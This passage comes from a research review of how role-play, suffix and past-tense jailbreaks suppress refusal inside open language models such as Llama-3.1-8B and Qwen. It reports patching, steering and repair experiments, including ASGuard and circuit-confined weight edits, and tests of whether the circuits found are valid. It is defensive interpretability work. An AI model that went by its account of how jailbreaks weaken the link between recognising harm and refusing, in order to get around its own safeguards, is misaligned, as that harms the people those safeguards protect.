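If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), the score is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. They calculate it at the tokens of the request and again at the template tokens just before the reply, where the answer begins. Here are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the answer, refusal lost | At the answer, refusal kept |
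|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no value in the last column because it never refused a wrapped AdvBench request. In the other models, scores at the request were similar whether or not the attack worked (0.74 to 0.83 when the model still refused), so the difference is clearer at the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call the connection from recognising harm to refusing the "safety relay", and conclude that role-play weakens this connection without erasing the recognition of harm.

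Results on HarmBench showed the same pattern with higher scores, as did Llama-3.1-70B under the security-exercise wrapper and the three smaller models on automatically generated role-play prompts. Qwen3 complied about as often when it reasoned before answering as when it did not. Behavioural evidence from *Knowing-but-Doing*, by Qin, Lian and colleagues, also fits this account. The paper found that models in role-play could note a safety risk in their written reasoning and still comply. It also found that a persona's effect depends on its content, since benign personas made models safer and malicious ones made them less safe.

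The architecture partly explains the strong signal at the request. Information flows only forward through the text, so a suffix placed after the request can't change anything at the request's tokens. Only the persona and scenario could have weakened the signal there.

The low score at the answer is also ambiguous, because r, like the refusal direction, mixes harm with the decision to refuse. A model that is about to answer both requests will lose much of r whatever made it comply, so the score shows where a change occurs but not what caused it.

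Small groups were another concern, since Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests under the academic wrapper and five under the military one. The researchers repeated the comparison with a common reference taken from separate requests, including only wrappers with at least 5, 10 or 20 requests that Llama still refused, and found that the gap remained at all three thresholds.

They also separated the length of δ from its direction, which showed that the signal mainly shrinks. In Llama on AdvBench, δ was 99% as long as r at the request but only 29% as long at the answer, and its cosine similarity with r fell from 0.81 to 0.47. In all 20 combinations of model, collection and wrapper, δ at the answer was proportionally shorter when the attack succeeded, but its direction was further from r in only 13.

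### Steering and its cost

The relay scores are correlations, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by changing the states at the answer and letting the model reply. On held-out requests, they moved the states toward the average for prompts without the scenario. With no persona in the prompt, this reduced harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models. The matching edit for the suffix reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0 points.

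In a related test on three of the models, a scenario edit raised refusal by 35.4 points when applied at the answer, but by only 2.9 points when applied at the last few tokens of the request.

The cost was that models began to refuse benign requests. The scenario edit raised benign refusal by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These averages conceal a large difference between neighbouring layers of Llama, shown here for the military wrapper:

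| Layer edited | Fall in harmful compliance | Rise in benign refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 13 | 91.1 points | 65.5 points |

At layer 13, much of the apparent repair may be a general push toward refusal. The researchers therefore use these edits to explain the jailbreak and don't propose them as defences.

### Finding the components in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues limited their search inside the model to Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench and the security-exercise wrapper. The jailbreak they studied most closely contains the scenario and the suffix but no persona. To study each part's effect, they replaced a component's output with its output on the same prompt without that part. They made all replacements at the template tokens before the answer.

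They screened attention and MLP outputs in eight layers on 128 requests, then tested single heads and groups of heads on panels of 32. After fixing their choices, they checked them on another 128 requests and then on 258 reserved ones. They also ran every replacement in reverse, putting the jailbreak's output into the prompt that lacked the scenario or suffix. On the reserved requests, harmful compliance changed as follows:

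| Component | Output restored in the jailbreak | Jailbreak output put into the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 (scenario) | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
| MLP in layer 10 (suffix) | −33.3 points | +10.9 points |
| Three heads in layer 12 (suffix) | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |

The effects on the 128 checking requests were nearly the same. They were much larger on the panels used to choose the heads (81.2 points for the scenario heads and 59.4 for the suffix heads), which is why the separate requests were needed.

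In the steering experiments, the unedited jailbreak produced harmful compliance on 71.7% of the same 258 requests. If the rate was similar here, restoring the three scenario heads stopped more than three quarters of the harmful compliance.

The reverse replacements have weaker effects because these components depend on the rest of the jailbreak. By the interaction formula given earlier, the scenario heads' interaction with everything else is 56.2 − 20.5 = +35.7 points, so their jailbroken outputs have a much larger effect when the rest of the model is also processing the scenario.

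Adding the persona reverses this pattern. The researchers didn't confirm any head groups with the persona present, but they did test some whole attention and MLP outputs both with and without it:

| Component | Persona | Fall when restored | Rise when put into the other prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 (scenario) | Absent | 37.2 | 10.9 | +26.3 |
| Attention, layer 15 (scenario) | Present | 8.5 | 24.4 | −15.9 |
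| MLP, layer 10 (suffix) | Absent | 33.3 | 10.9 | +22.4 |
| MLP, layer 10 (suffix) | Present | 11.2 | 28.7 | −17.5 |

The signs match those of the behavioural interactions between scenario and suffix. With the persona present, the model can apparently comply in other ways, so restoring one component has little effect. A repair built on the persona-free prompt could therefore fail against the complete wrapper. An early screen comparing the complete wrapper with the plain request also pointed to a different component, the attention output in layer 12, where replacement cut harmful compliance by 46.1 points.

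### Controls, labels and benign requests

The researchers compared the scenario heads with random groups of three heads from the same layer. Two of these groups raised harmful compliance by 0.4 and 16.3 points. A third lowered it by 37.2 points, but that group happened to include one of the scenario heads. The main plots omit this group, which appears in an appendix. The overlap makes it a poor control and suggests that one head may account for much of the scenario heads' effect. On the selection panel, replacing that head alone had reduced harmful compliance by 46.9 points.

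Restoring the three selected heads also had a larger effect than restoring the whole attention output of layer 15 (56.2 points against 37.2). Some of the other heads in that layer must have had the opposite effect, as the group with the +16.3-point effect suggests.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main results. For each component, the researchers had 516 labels, one before and one after the replacement for every request. At least 145 of these labels would have to change to erase the scenario heads' effect, and at least 76 to erase the suffix heads' effect. The 1.2-point reverse effect of the suffix heads depends on only three labels.

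Unlike steering, restoring the three components in the jailbreak barely changed benign refusal (by at most 0.8 points). But the jailbreak wording had already spoiled most benign replies, so the replacements had little useful behaviour left to damage. Only 14.3% of benign replies were useful, and 57.4% were disrupted. The judge also labelled 31.4% as harmful compliance, perhaps because the wording drew some replies toward unsafe material or because the judge misread defensive or ambiguous content.

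The researchers also tested what the scenario heads respond to. Llama refused every sampled prompt that asked it to carry out an activity, but often complied when the wording asked for an analysis. Copying the heads' outputs from the activity prompts into the analysis prompts cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, so the heads might be distinguishing action from analysis. If so, copying between two wordings of the analysis request should have changed nothing, but it changed harmful compliance by −12.5 points in one test and +25.0 in another. The heads respond to the wording in some way, but the study doesn't establish what they detect.

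### Dividing credit for the suffix

Two components carry part of the suffix's effect, the MLP in layer 10 and the three heads in layer 12. The researchers replaced them separately and together on 32 of the checking requests. Each request is worth 3.125 points, so the results are easier to judge as counts:

| Components restored | Fall in harmful compliance | Net number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 40.6 points | 13 |
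| Heads only | 34.4 points | 11 |
| Both | 53.1 points | 17 |

The separate effects add up to 75.0 points, 21.9 points (seven replies) more than the joint effect. The simplest explanation is that restoring either component alone was enough to stop the jailbreak on those seven. The jailbreak would then have needed both components in order to succeed, as in an AND gate.

The overlap could also come from testing both repairs on the same few requests. Once one repair makes a reply harmless, the other can't do so again, so two strong repairs are bound to overlap. Replacing a random group of heads raised harmful compliance on this panel by 21.9 points, so the rate before any replacement can't have been above 78.1%. The separate effects nearly reach that limit.

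Shapley values split the 21.9 points evenly between the components:

MLP: 40.6 − ½ × 21.9 ≈ 29.7 points

Heads: 34.4 − ½ × 21.9 ≈ 23.4 points

The two shares add up to the joint effect of 53.1. The MLP's larger share comes from a difference of two replies. On the 258 reserved requests, its share was again larger, at 33.3 points to 29.5, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The evidence supports giving both components substantial credit but not ranking them.

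### Why the freezing test didn't find a pathway

The MLP comes two layers before the heads, so it could act by changing what they receive. But the MLP's effect stayed at 40.6 points when Chowdhury and colleagues froze the heads at their jailbroken outputs in the test described earlier.

Holding a random group of heads fixed reduced the effect to 34.4 points, a larger reduction than from fixing the heads in the supposed pathway. Replacing the same random heads raised harmful compliance by 21.9 points, so they were not an inert control. The confidence interval for the difference between the two tests runs from −15.6 to 0.0 points, which gives no evidence of a stronger route through the selected heads.

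The joint replacement is also evidence against a simple chain in which the MLP acts only through these heads. In such a chain, restoring the heads should have recovered at least as much refusal as restoring the MLP, but it recovered slightly less.

Searches for other routes had the opposite difficulty. On another panel, holding the MLP in layer 15 fixed cut the scenario heads' effect from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but holding the MLP in layer 16 fixed, as a control, cut it by the same amount. The drop is therefore not evidence of a pathway through the layer 15 MLP in particular.

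### Was this recruitment?

Restoring the scenario heads brings refusal back. This kind of patching can't show whether the scenario had made the heads oppose refusal or only stop supporting it, because refusal would return in either case.

To decide between these possibilities, at least for direct effects, one would measure the signed projection of each head's output onto the refusal direction at the start of the answer, both on the plain request and under the jailbreak. Removing the heads from the jailbroken run would also capture their effects through later layers.

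The study's appendices contain neither measurement. They give the behavioural effect of each replacement and the relay scores, but not how much each head writes toward or against refusal. The researchers leave open whether the heads act through the signal that the relay score measures at the answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* score individual heads by their contribution to refusal, but in different models, so their results can't settle the question for Llama-3.1-8B.

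The replacement outputs come from a prompt that still contains the suffix, whereas recruitment is defined here by comparing the jailbreak with the plain request. The suffix could already have changed the heads' outputs before the scenario was added. A signed measurement would need the plain request, the request with only the suffix, and the request with both the suffix and the scenario.

The relay score can't show whether more general components were also recruited, because it subtracts the result for the benign request from the result for the harmful one. This cancels out any head that responds to the wrapper equally on both requests. The fall in the score therefore shows only that a response specific to harm has weakened.

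In three of the models, the part of the scenario edit that lay along the ordinary harmful-minus-benign direction produced 25.3 of the edit's 27.7 points of added refusal. Restoring lost support for refusal would move the state in that direction, but so would cancelling new opposition to it, so the direction of the repair doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

The wrapper may also strengthen some resistance. In the first screen of 128 requests, replacing the layer-12 MLP's output with its output from the prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 30.5 points. The matching replacement for the suffix raised it by 28.1 points. That layer's response to the wrapper therefore seems to have been limiting compliance, which would agree with Agarwal's finding in another model that refusal features became more active under role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't repeat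 the layer-12 test on their reserved requests.

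## Testing whether the localisation holds

In the role-play study, restoring three heads stopped much of the harmful compliance, but a result like that can mislead because other heads might have worked just as well, or the change might have pushed the model toward refusing everything. Researchers can check for these problems with the tests in the table, where "removing" a component means returning it to its activity on the plain request.

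| Test | What the experimenter does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keeps the circuit as the jailbreak made it and removes everything else | The model refuses again |
| Completeness | Removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model | The circuit and the model respond differently |
| Minimality | Removes each component of the circuit, alone and along with others | Some component never makes a difference |
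| Matched random components | Repeats the intervention on random components of the same type, number and depth | The random components work as well |
| Held-out requests | Uses requests that played no part in the search | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Other attacks | Uses jailbreaks of other kinds | The effect disappears |
| Other models | Repeats the whole search in another model | No comparable group turns up |
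| Coherent output | Reads full replies after the intervention | The replies are neither refusals nor answers |
| Unchanged benign behaviour | Tries harmless requests and ordinary tasks | The model refuses them or does them worse |

If a localisation fails on other attacks or models, this narrows the claim but does not disprove it. Heads that matter for only one attack are still worth finding, as long as nobody presents them as the mechanism behind jailbreaks in general. But if random components have the same effect, the search has not localised anything.

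### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the most common test, partly because it takes only one extra run per prompt. It is also easy to pass, since a circuit that includes most of the model will reproduce most of its behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore added two stricter tests. Write F for the behaviour, M for the whole model, C for the circuit and K for any group of components in the circuit:

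completeness: F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every K

minimality: for each component v in C, F(C without K) and F(C without K and v) differ for at least one K

Suppose a jailbreak recruits three heads, and the model complies only if C is active along with either A or B. A fourth head, D, has no effect. Four proposed circuits would score as follows:

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
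|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Yes | No | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit with A and C is incomplete because removing A stops compliance in the circuit but not in the whole model, where B produces it instead. A developer who trusted this circuit and repaired only A would find that the jailbreak still worked.

The minimality test needs the group K for the same reason. Removing A alone from the circuit of three has no effect, so a test without K would discard A, even though A matters once B is gone.

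Checking completeness for every group K is impossible in a large circuit, because the number of groups doubles with each added component. Researchers instead test random groups, groups of heads with the same role, and groups that a search algorithm picks to maximise the difference between the circuit's results and the model's.

### Why different circuits can pass the same test

The circuits A–C and B–C are both perfectly faithful, although they share only one head. So when components are interchangeable, two research teams can find different circuits and both report success. Backup components, described earlier, cause the same problem.

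Cancellation is another cause, and it matters especially in a search for anti-refusal components. Suppose four heads contribute to the refusal score under a jailbreak, and the model complies when the total is below zero:

| Head | Contribution | In the proposed circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | Yes |
| Q | −4 | Yes |
| R | +2 | No |
| S | −2 | No |

The whole model and the proposed circuit both score −1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. It also passes the completeness test, because R and S cancel each other out no matter which other heads the experimenter removes. But the circuit leaves out S, an anti-refusal head whose removal would raise the total to +1 and restore refusal. The experimenter has to remove components outside the circuit one at a time to find S.

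The result also depends on the choice of method. A circuit that is faithful when the rest of the model is set to its average activity may fail when the rest is set to zero. Averaging over prompts can hide two mechanisms in one circuit, as Rai and colleagues found. Changing the cut-off for weak edges changes which heads are included. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is *the* mechanism. It helps to repeat the search with different settings and report which components appear every time.

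### Random components, new requests and side effects

A single random group is a poor control because it may be unusually weak or may include an important component, as it did in the role-play study. If the selected group has a larger effect than each of 19 random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. The random groups should also match the selected one in depth, since a change in an early layer affects more of the model than the same change near the end.

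Held-out requests matter because a search picks the components with the largest measured effects, and some of those effects are partly due to chance. The comparison is most reliable when researchers fix the components, settings and scoring before looking at the held-out requests.

Tests of benign behaviour should include ordinary requests, to show whether the model still works, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to show whether it has become overcautious. Factual questions are worth adding too. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing unsafe requests with declining questions the model can't answer. They used 213 sets of four matched prompts: an unsafe request, a question the model can't answer, and a harmless or answerable control for each.

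In six models, the direction from control to safety refusal and the direction from control to knowledge refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly. Son and colleagues didn't test any repairs, but the overlap suggests that a repair that strengthens refusal in general could also make a model claim ignorance of things it knows.

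### The evidence against compact circuits

Some studies have looked for a small set of components behind refusal and failed to find one. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time. No single removal changed the share of harmful requests the model refused. The removals did change the model's scores for the next token, so a fault in the method doesn't explain the result.

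Heavier removal eliminated the refusal phrases but turned the replies into gibberish. In the most extreme case, the model produced the same meaningless text for every prompt, harmful or harmless. Kwon also found no single component that selectively controlled refusal in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, so the negative result isn't limited to very small models.

This is good evidence against a single indispensable head, but weaker evidence against a small group. The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused every plain harmful request, so removing a head could have weakened refusal considerably without changing any reply. Testing heads one at a time also misses heads that can replace each other. Kwon didn't test MLP neurons or learned features, and notes that a compact mechanism could exist there.

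*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026) measured how widely the model spreads the work. For each attention head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it scored how specifically the head wrote along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply:

| Heads, from highest score | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 11.7% |
| Top 10 | 45% |
| Top 67 | 80% |

These shares exclude the MLP layers, which supplied another 38% of what the model wrote along that direction. The heads' contributions are widespread but uneven, since each of the top ten heads accounts for 4.5% of the total on average, and each of the next 57 for about 0.6%.

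One of the ten heads wrote against refusal. The published scores add up to 45% only if this head's score is counted as positive, so the figure is a share of all writing along the direction, whether for or against refusal. Its presence among the ten shows that an anti-refusal component can be active on ordinary requests, without any jailbreak.

These figures come from plain requests in matched harmful and harmless versions, so the study doesn't show which heads a jailbreak would activate or suppress. The scores measure only direct contributions, so they could miss a few early heads that control many of the 67. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal, because it declined only about 17% of requests at the most harmful level of one test.

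### Why a small group could still control one attack

A jailbreak can have a compact circuit even when refusal does not. Suppose that 50 heads each add 0.1 to the refusal score, for a total of 5, and that a jailbreak makes three other heads each subtract 2. The total falls to −1 and the model complies. Removing any one of the 50 heads on the plain request lowers the score only to 4.9, but returning the three other heads to their level on the plain request brings the jailbroken score back to 5, and the model refuses again.

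The two negative results above concern components like the 50. Neither study searched for components like the three. That search would require comparing a successful jailbreak with either the plain request or a failed jailbreak.

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) searched four models for attention heads linked to their main attack, which rewords a request in the past tense. The search selected 7 to 11 heads in each model. Setting these heads to zero lowered attack success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the search for two other attacks. It selected four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. Only one head appeared in more than one of the three lists.

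This supports a narrow claim that a few heads can affect one attack on one model. With these heads set to zero, the attack on Llama still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 42%, so the selected heads are probably only part of the mechanism, or other heads took over their function.

### Repair as a test

If researchers have found the right subcircuit, changing it should stop the attack and affect little else. This test is demanding because it combines several of the others. The change has to work on new requests, keep replies coherent and preserve benign behaviour. It should also work better than the same change made at randomly chosen sites. Stopping the attack is weak evidence on its own, because a change that makes the model refuse everything would also stop it.

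### How ASGuard works

Park and colleagues built their method, ASGuard, as a repair. It has three stages, the first of which compares circuits from successful and failed attacks:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and reword each one 20 times in the present tense and 20 times in the past tense.
2. Collect cases where the model refused the present-tense version but complied with the past-tense one, and others where it refused both.
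3. Find a circuit for each set with a form of edge attribution patching that averages the slope over 100 points between the two runs, which reduces the errors described earlier.
4. Keep the attention heads that appear only in the circuits for successful attacks.

Comparing successful attacks with failed ones is useful because both sets contain past-tense requests, so a head that merely responds to the past tense should appear in both circuits and drop out. But Park and colleagues built the circuits by attaching a harmful answer to each successful request and a safe answer to each failed one, so some of the selected heads may respond to the answer without helping to cause it. Every MLP layer appeared in both circuits, so this method can't show whether any of them matter to the attack.

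The second stage adjusts the selected heads without removing them. Each number in a head's output gets its own multiplier:

new output = original output × s (one value of s for each number)

Training changes only these multipliers, with the aim of making the model refuse the harmful requests. For the 11 heads in Llama, there are about 1,400 multipliers, compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. A developer can then build the multipliers into the model's weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

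In the third stage, a developer fixes stronger multipliers in place, trains the rest of the model to refuse past-tense harmful requests, and then removes the multipliers. This is meant to make the model learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the selected heads, and keep it after the multipliers are removed.

The training objective limits what we can learn about recruitment from ASGuard. Training searches for multipliers that produce refusal, and the heads' scaled activity may be very different from their activity on the plain request. Training could therefore make a head promote refusal even if it had no role in the jailbreak.

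### What ASGuard achieved, and what it cost

The main results are below. Needless refusals are the share of prompts refused in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Attack success, original | Heads scaled only | Full ASGuard | Needless refusals, original | Full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 13% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
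| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 37% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 26% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 17% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

ASGuard made the attack much less successful in all four models. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.2 points of the originals. The last stage was important for preserving these scores, because scaling alone had lowered Gemma's from 72.2% to 50.3%.

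The repairs increased needless refusals by 18 to 58 percentage points. These are difficult prompts, so the increase on everyday requests would probably be smaller. Still, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 12.9% to 70.5%, so the repair affected much more than the model's response to one attack.

Park and colleagues describe the method as surgical and report that it has the best overall score on three of the four models. That score averages the fall in attack success with three other measures, and needless refusals count for only a sixth of it. A developer who cared more about needless refusals might prefer a weaker repair. On Qwen, for example, RepBend, an existing training method, lowered attack success to 30% without increasing them.

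The results on other attacks also suggest a general push toward refusal. After the Llama model was repaired against past-tense requests, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1% and LogiBreak's fell from 30% to 15%. This broader resistance is useful for a developer, but it counts against the idea that the repair fixed only one attack's subcircuit, because the heads selected for the three attacks were almost entirely different.

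When Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuits after the repair, ten of Llama's 11 selected heads no longer appeared among those specific to successful attacks. That fits the claim that the model stopped relying on them. But two other heads now appeared there, and the circuits would also change if the model refused nearly everything.

The main gap is the lack of a test on held-out requests. The search, the training and the attack test all drew on the same set of 100 requests, and the paper describes no split between them, so attack success could fall less on unfamiliar requests. The judge also counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the highest harm rating, so it may have missed some partial compliance.

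### Would random heads work as well?

Park and colleagues tested this in Llama. They chose ten heads that appeared in neither circuit and put them through the same stages with the same settings:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 28.9% |
| Random heads, scaled only | 25% | 43.3% |
| Selected heads, scaled only | 13% | 66.2% |
| Random heads, scaled and fine-tuned | 5% | 89.0% |
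| Selected heads, scaled and fine-tuned | 8% | 66.8% |

After fine-tuning, random heads stop the attack slightly better than the selected heads, but the selected heads lead to 22 points fewer needless refusals.

The results are less favourable with scaling alone. Scaling the selected heads stopped more attacks than scaling the random ones, but also caused far more needless refusals. For each extra point of needless refusal, attack success fell by 0.8 points with the selected heads and 1.2 with the random ones. These ratios are only a rough guide, because stopping the last few attacks may cause more needless refusals than stopping the first few. Even so, the selected heads show an advantage only after fine-tuning, and that result comes from one comparison with one random group in one model.

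Ordinary fine-tuning, with no search for heads, is another useful control. Park and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of normal chat and refusals of past-tense requests, with refusals making up either 5% or 30%. For Llama, the smaller share gave 21% attack success and 50.8% needless refusals, and the larger share gave 3% and 80.3%. Interpolating linearly between these two results gives about 11% attack success at ASGuard's rate of needless refusals. ASGuard got 8%, which is only about three fewer successful attacks in a test of 100 requests.

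The same calculation gives ASGuard an advantage of about 8 points in OLMo and 14 in Qwen. The calculation doesn't work for Gemma, where both mixtures stopped the attack completely but reduced the model's general knowledge. Choosing where to intervene therefore seems to help, though how much varies widely between models. Random heads weren't tested in the other three models, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the particular heads and how much from the three-stage procedure.

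### Confining weight edits to a refusal circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, also used a circuit to decide where to change a model, but for a different purpose. They wanted models to refuse five categories of request, such as crime and legal advice, that the models often answered. There was no jailbreak. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare matched harmful and benign prompts, using the same form of edge attribution patching as ASGuard, and score the channels that carry each MLP layer's output back to the residual stream.
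2. Select the highest-scoring channels in each layer, which usually hold less than 5% of the model's weights.
3. Train two copies of the model on harmful prompts, changing only those weights. One copy learns to begin with a refusal and the other to begin with agreement.
4. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model.

new weights = original weights + α × (refusing copy − agreeing copy)

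The subtraction is meant to cancel changes that occurred in both copies and are unrelated to refusal. The constant α sets the strength of the edit. The edited model is an ordinary model that needs no intervention while it runs.

Across six models and five categories, the edits raised refusal of harmful requests from 1.0–64.6% to 24.4–93.8%, while refusal of harmless requests stayed between 1.0% and 10.6%. Confining the edits led to fewer needless refusals than applying the same kind of edit to all the weights. For crime, Llama-3.2-3B refused about 80% of harmful requests with either edit, but it also refused 37.4% of harmless requests with the unrestricted edit, compared with 1.8% with the confined one. In the published figures, refusal of harmless requests exceeded 10% in 16 of 30 unrestricted edits and in only one confined edit.

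These side effects look far smaller than ASGuard's, but the two studies aren't comparable. Kasliwal and colleagues used general harmless prompts, which the original models almost never refused, whereas ASGuard's test used harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Editing few weights may limit side effects wherever those weights are. To check that the location matters, Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-scoring channels in two models. In each cell below, the first number is refusal of harmful requests and the second is refusal of harmless ones:

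| Category | Gemma-3-4B, highest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B, highest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 12.8% | 80.4% / 1.8% | 91.2% / 23.8% |
| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 89.2% / 1.6% | 79.2% / 1.0% | 59.0% / 1.2% |
| Health | 47.2% / 1.0% | 82.8% / 36.4% | 34.4% / 3.4% | 21.0% / 1.3% |
| Legal | 24.4% / 2.8% | 82.0% / 37.6% | 27.8% / 4.8% | 7.6% / 0.2% |
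| Sexual | 93.8% / 4.6% | 84.6% / 15.4% | 52.0% / 6.2% | 12.8% / 1.0% |

Editing the highest-scoring channels usually worked better than editing the lowest-scoring ones. In Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring channels mostly made the model refuse harmless requests as well, and in Llama it often had little effect. But the paper's discussion leaves out some exceptions. For hate in Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring channels worked about as well as editing the supposed circuit. For crime in Llama, it raised refusal of harmful requests to 91.2%, so the capacity to produce refusal isn't confined to the selected channels.

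The strength of the edit could explain some of these differences. For legal requests in Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring channels produced much more refusal of both kinds. A larger α in the selected channels might have done the same, so a fair comparison of the two sites would require adjusting α until one of the two refusal rates matched.

The search also chose the lowest-scoring channels for having the least apparent effect, so they may be a weaker comparison than randomly chosen channels. The main experiments include no jailbreaks and no edits at random sites.

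The edits also affected other categories. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit in Gemma raised refusal of legal requests from 20% to 80%, a larger increase than for crime requests (from 75.6% to 90.6%). Kasliwal and colleagues present this as useful generalisation, but it is also evidence that the circuit isn't specific to crime. Similarly, ASGuard's effect on other attacks suggests that its repair isn't specific to the past tense.

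Neither study settles whether a repair works better at a located jailbreak circuit than elsewhere in the model. A better experiment would apply the same repair separately to the selected components and to perhaps 20 random groups of components at matching depths, adjusting the strength of each repair until all of them stopped the same share of held-out attacks. If the circuit is real, repairing the selected components should cause fewer needless refusals than repairing nearly all of the random groups.
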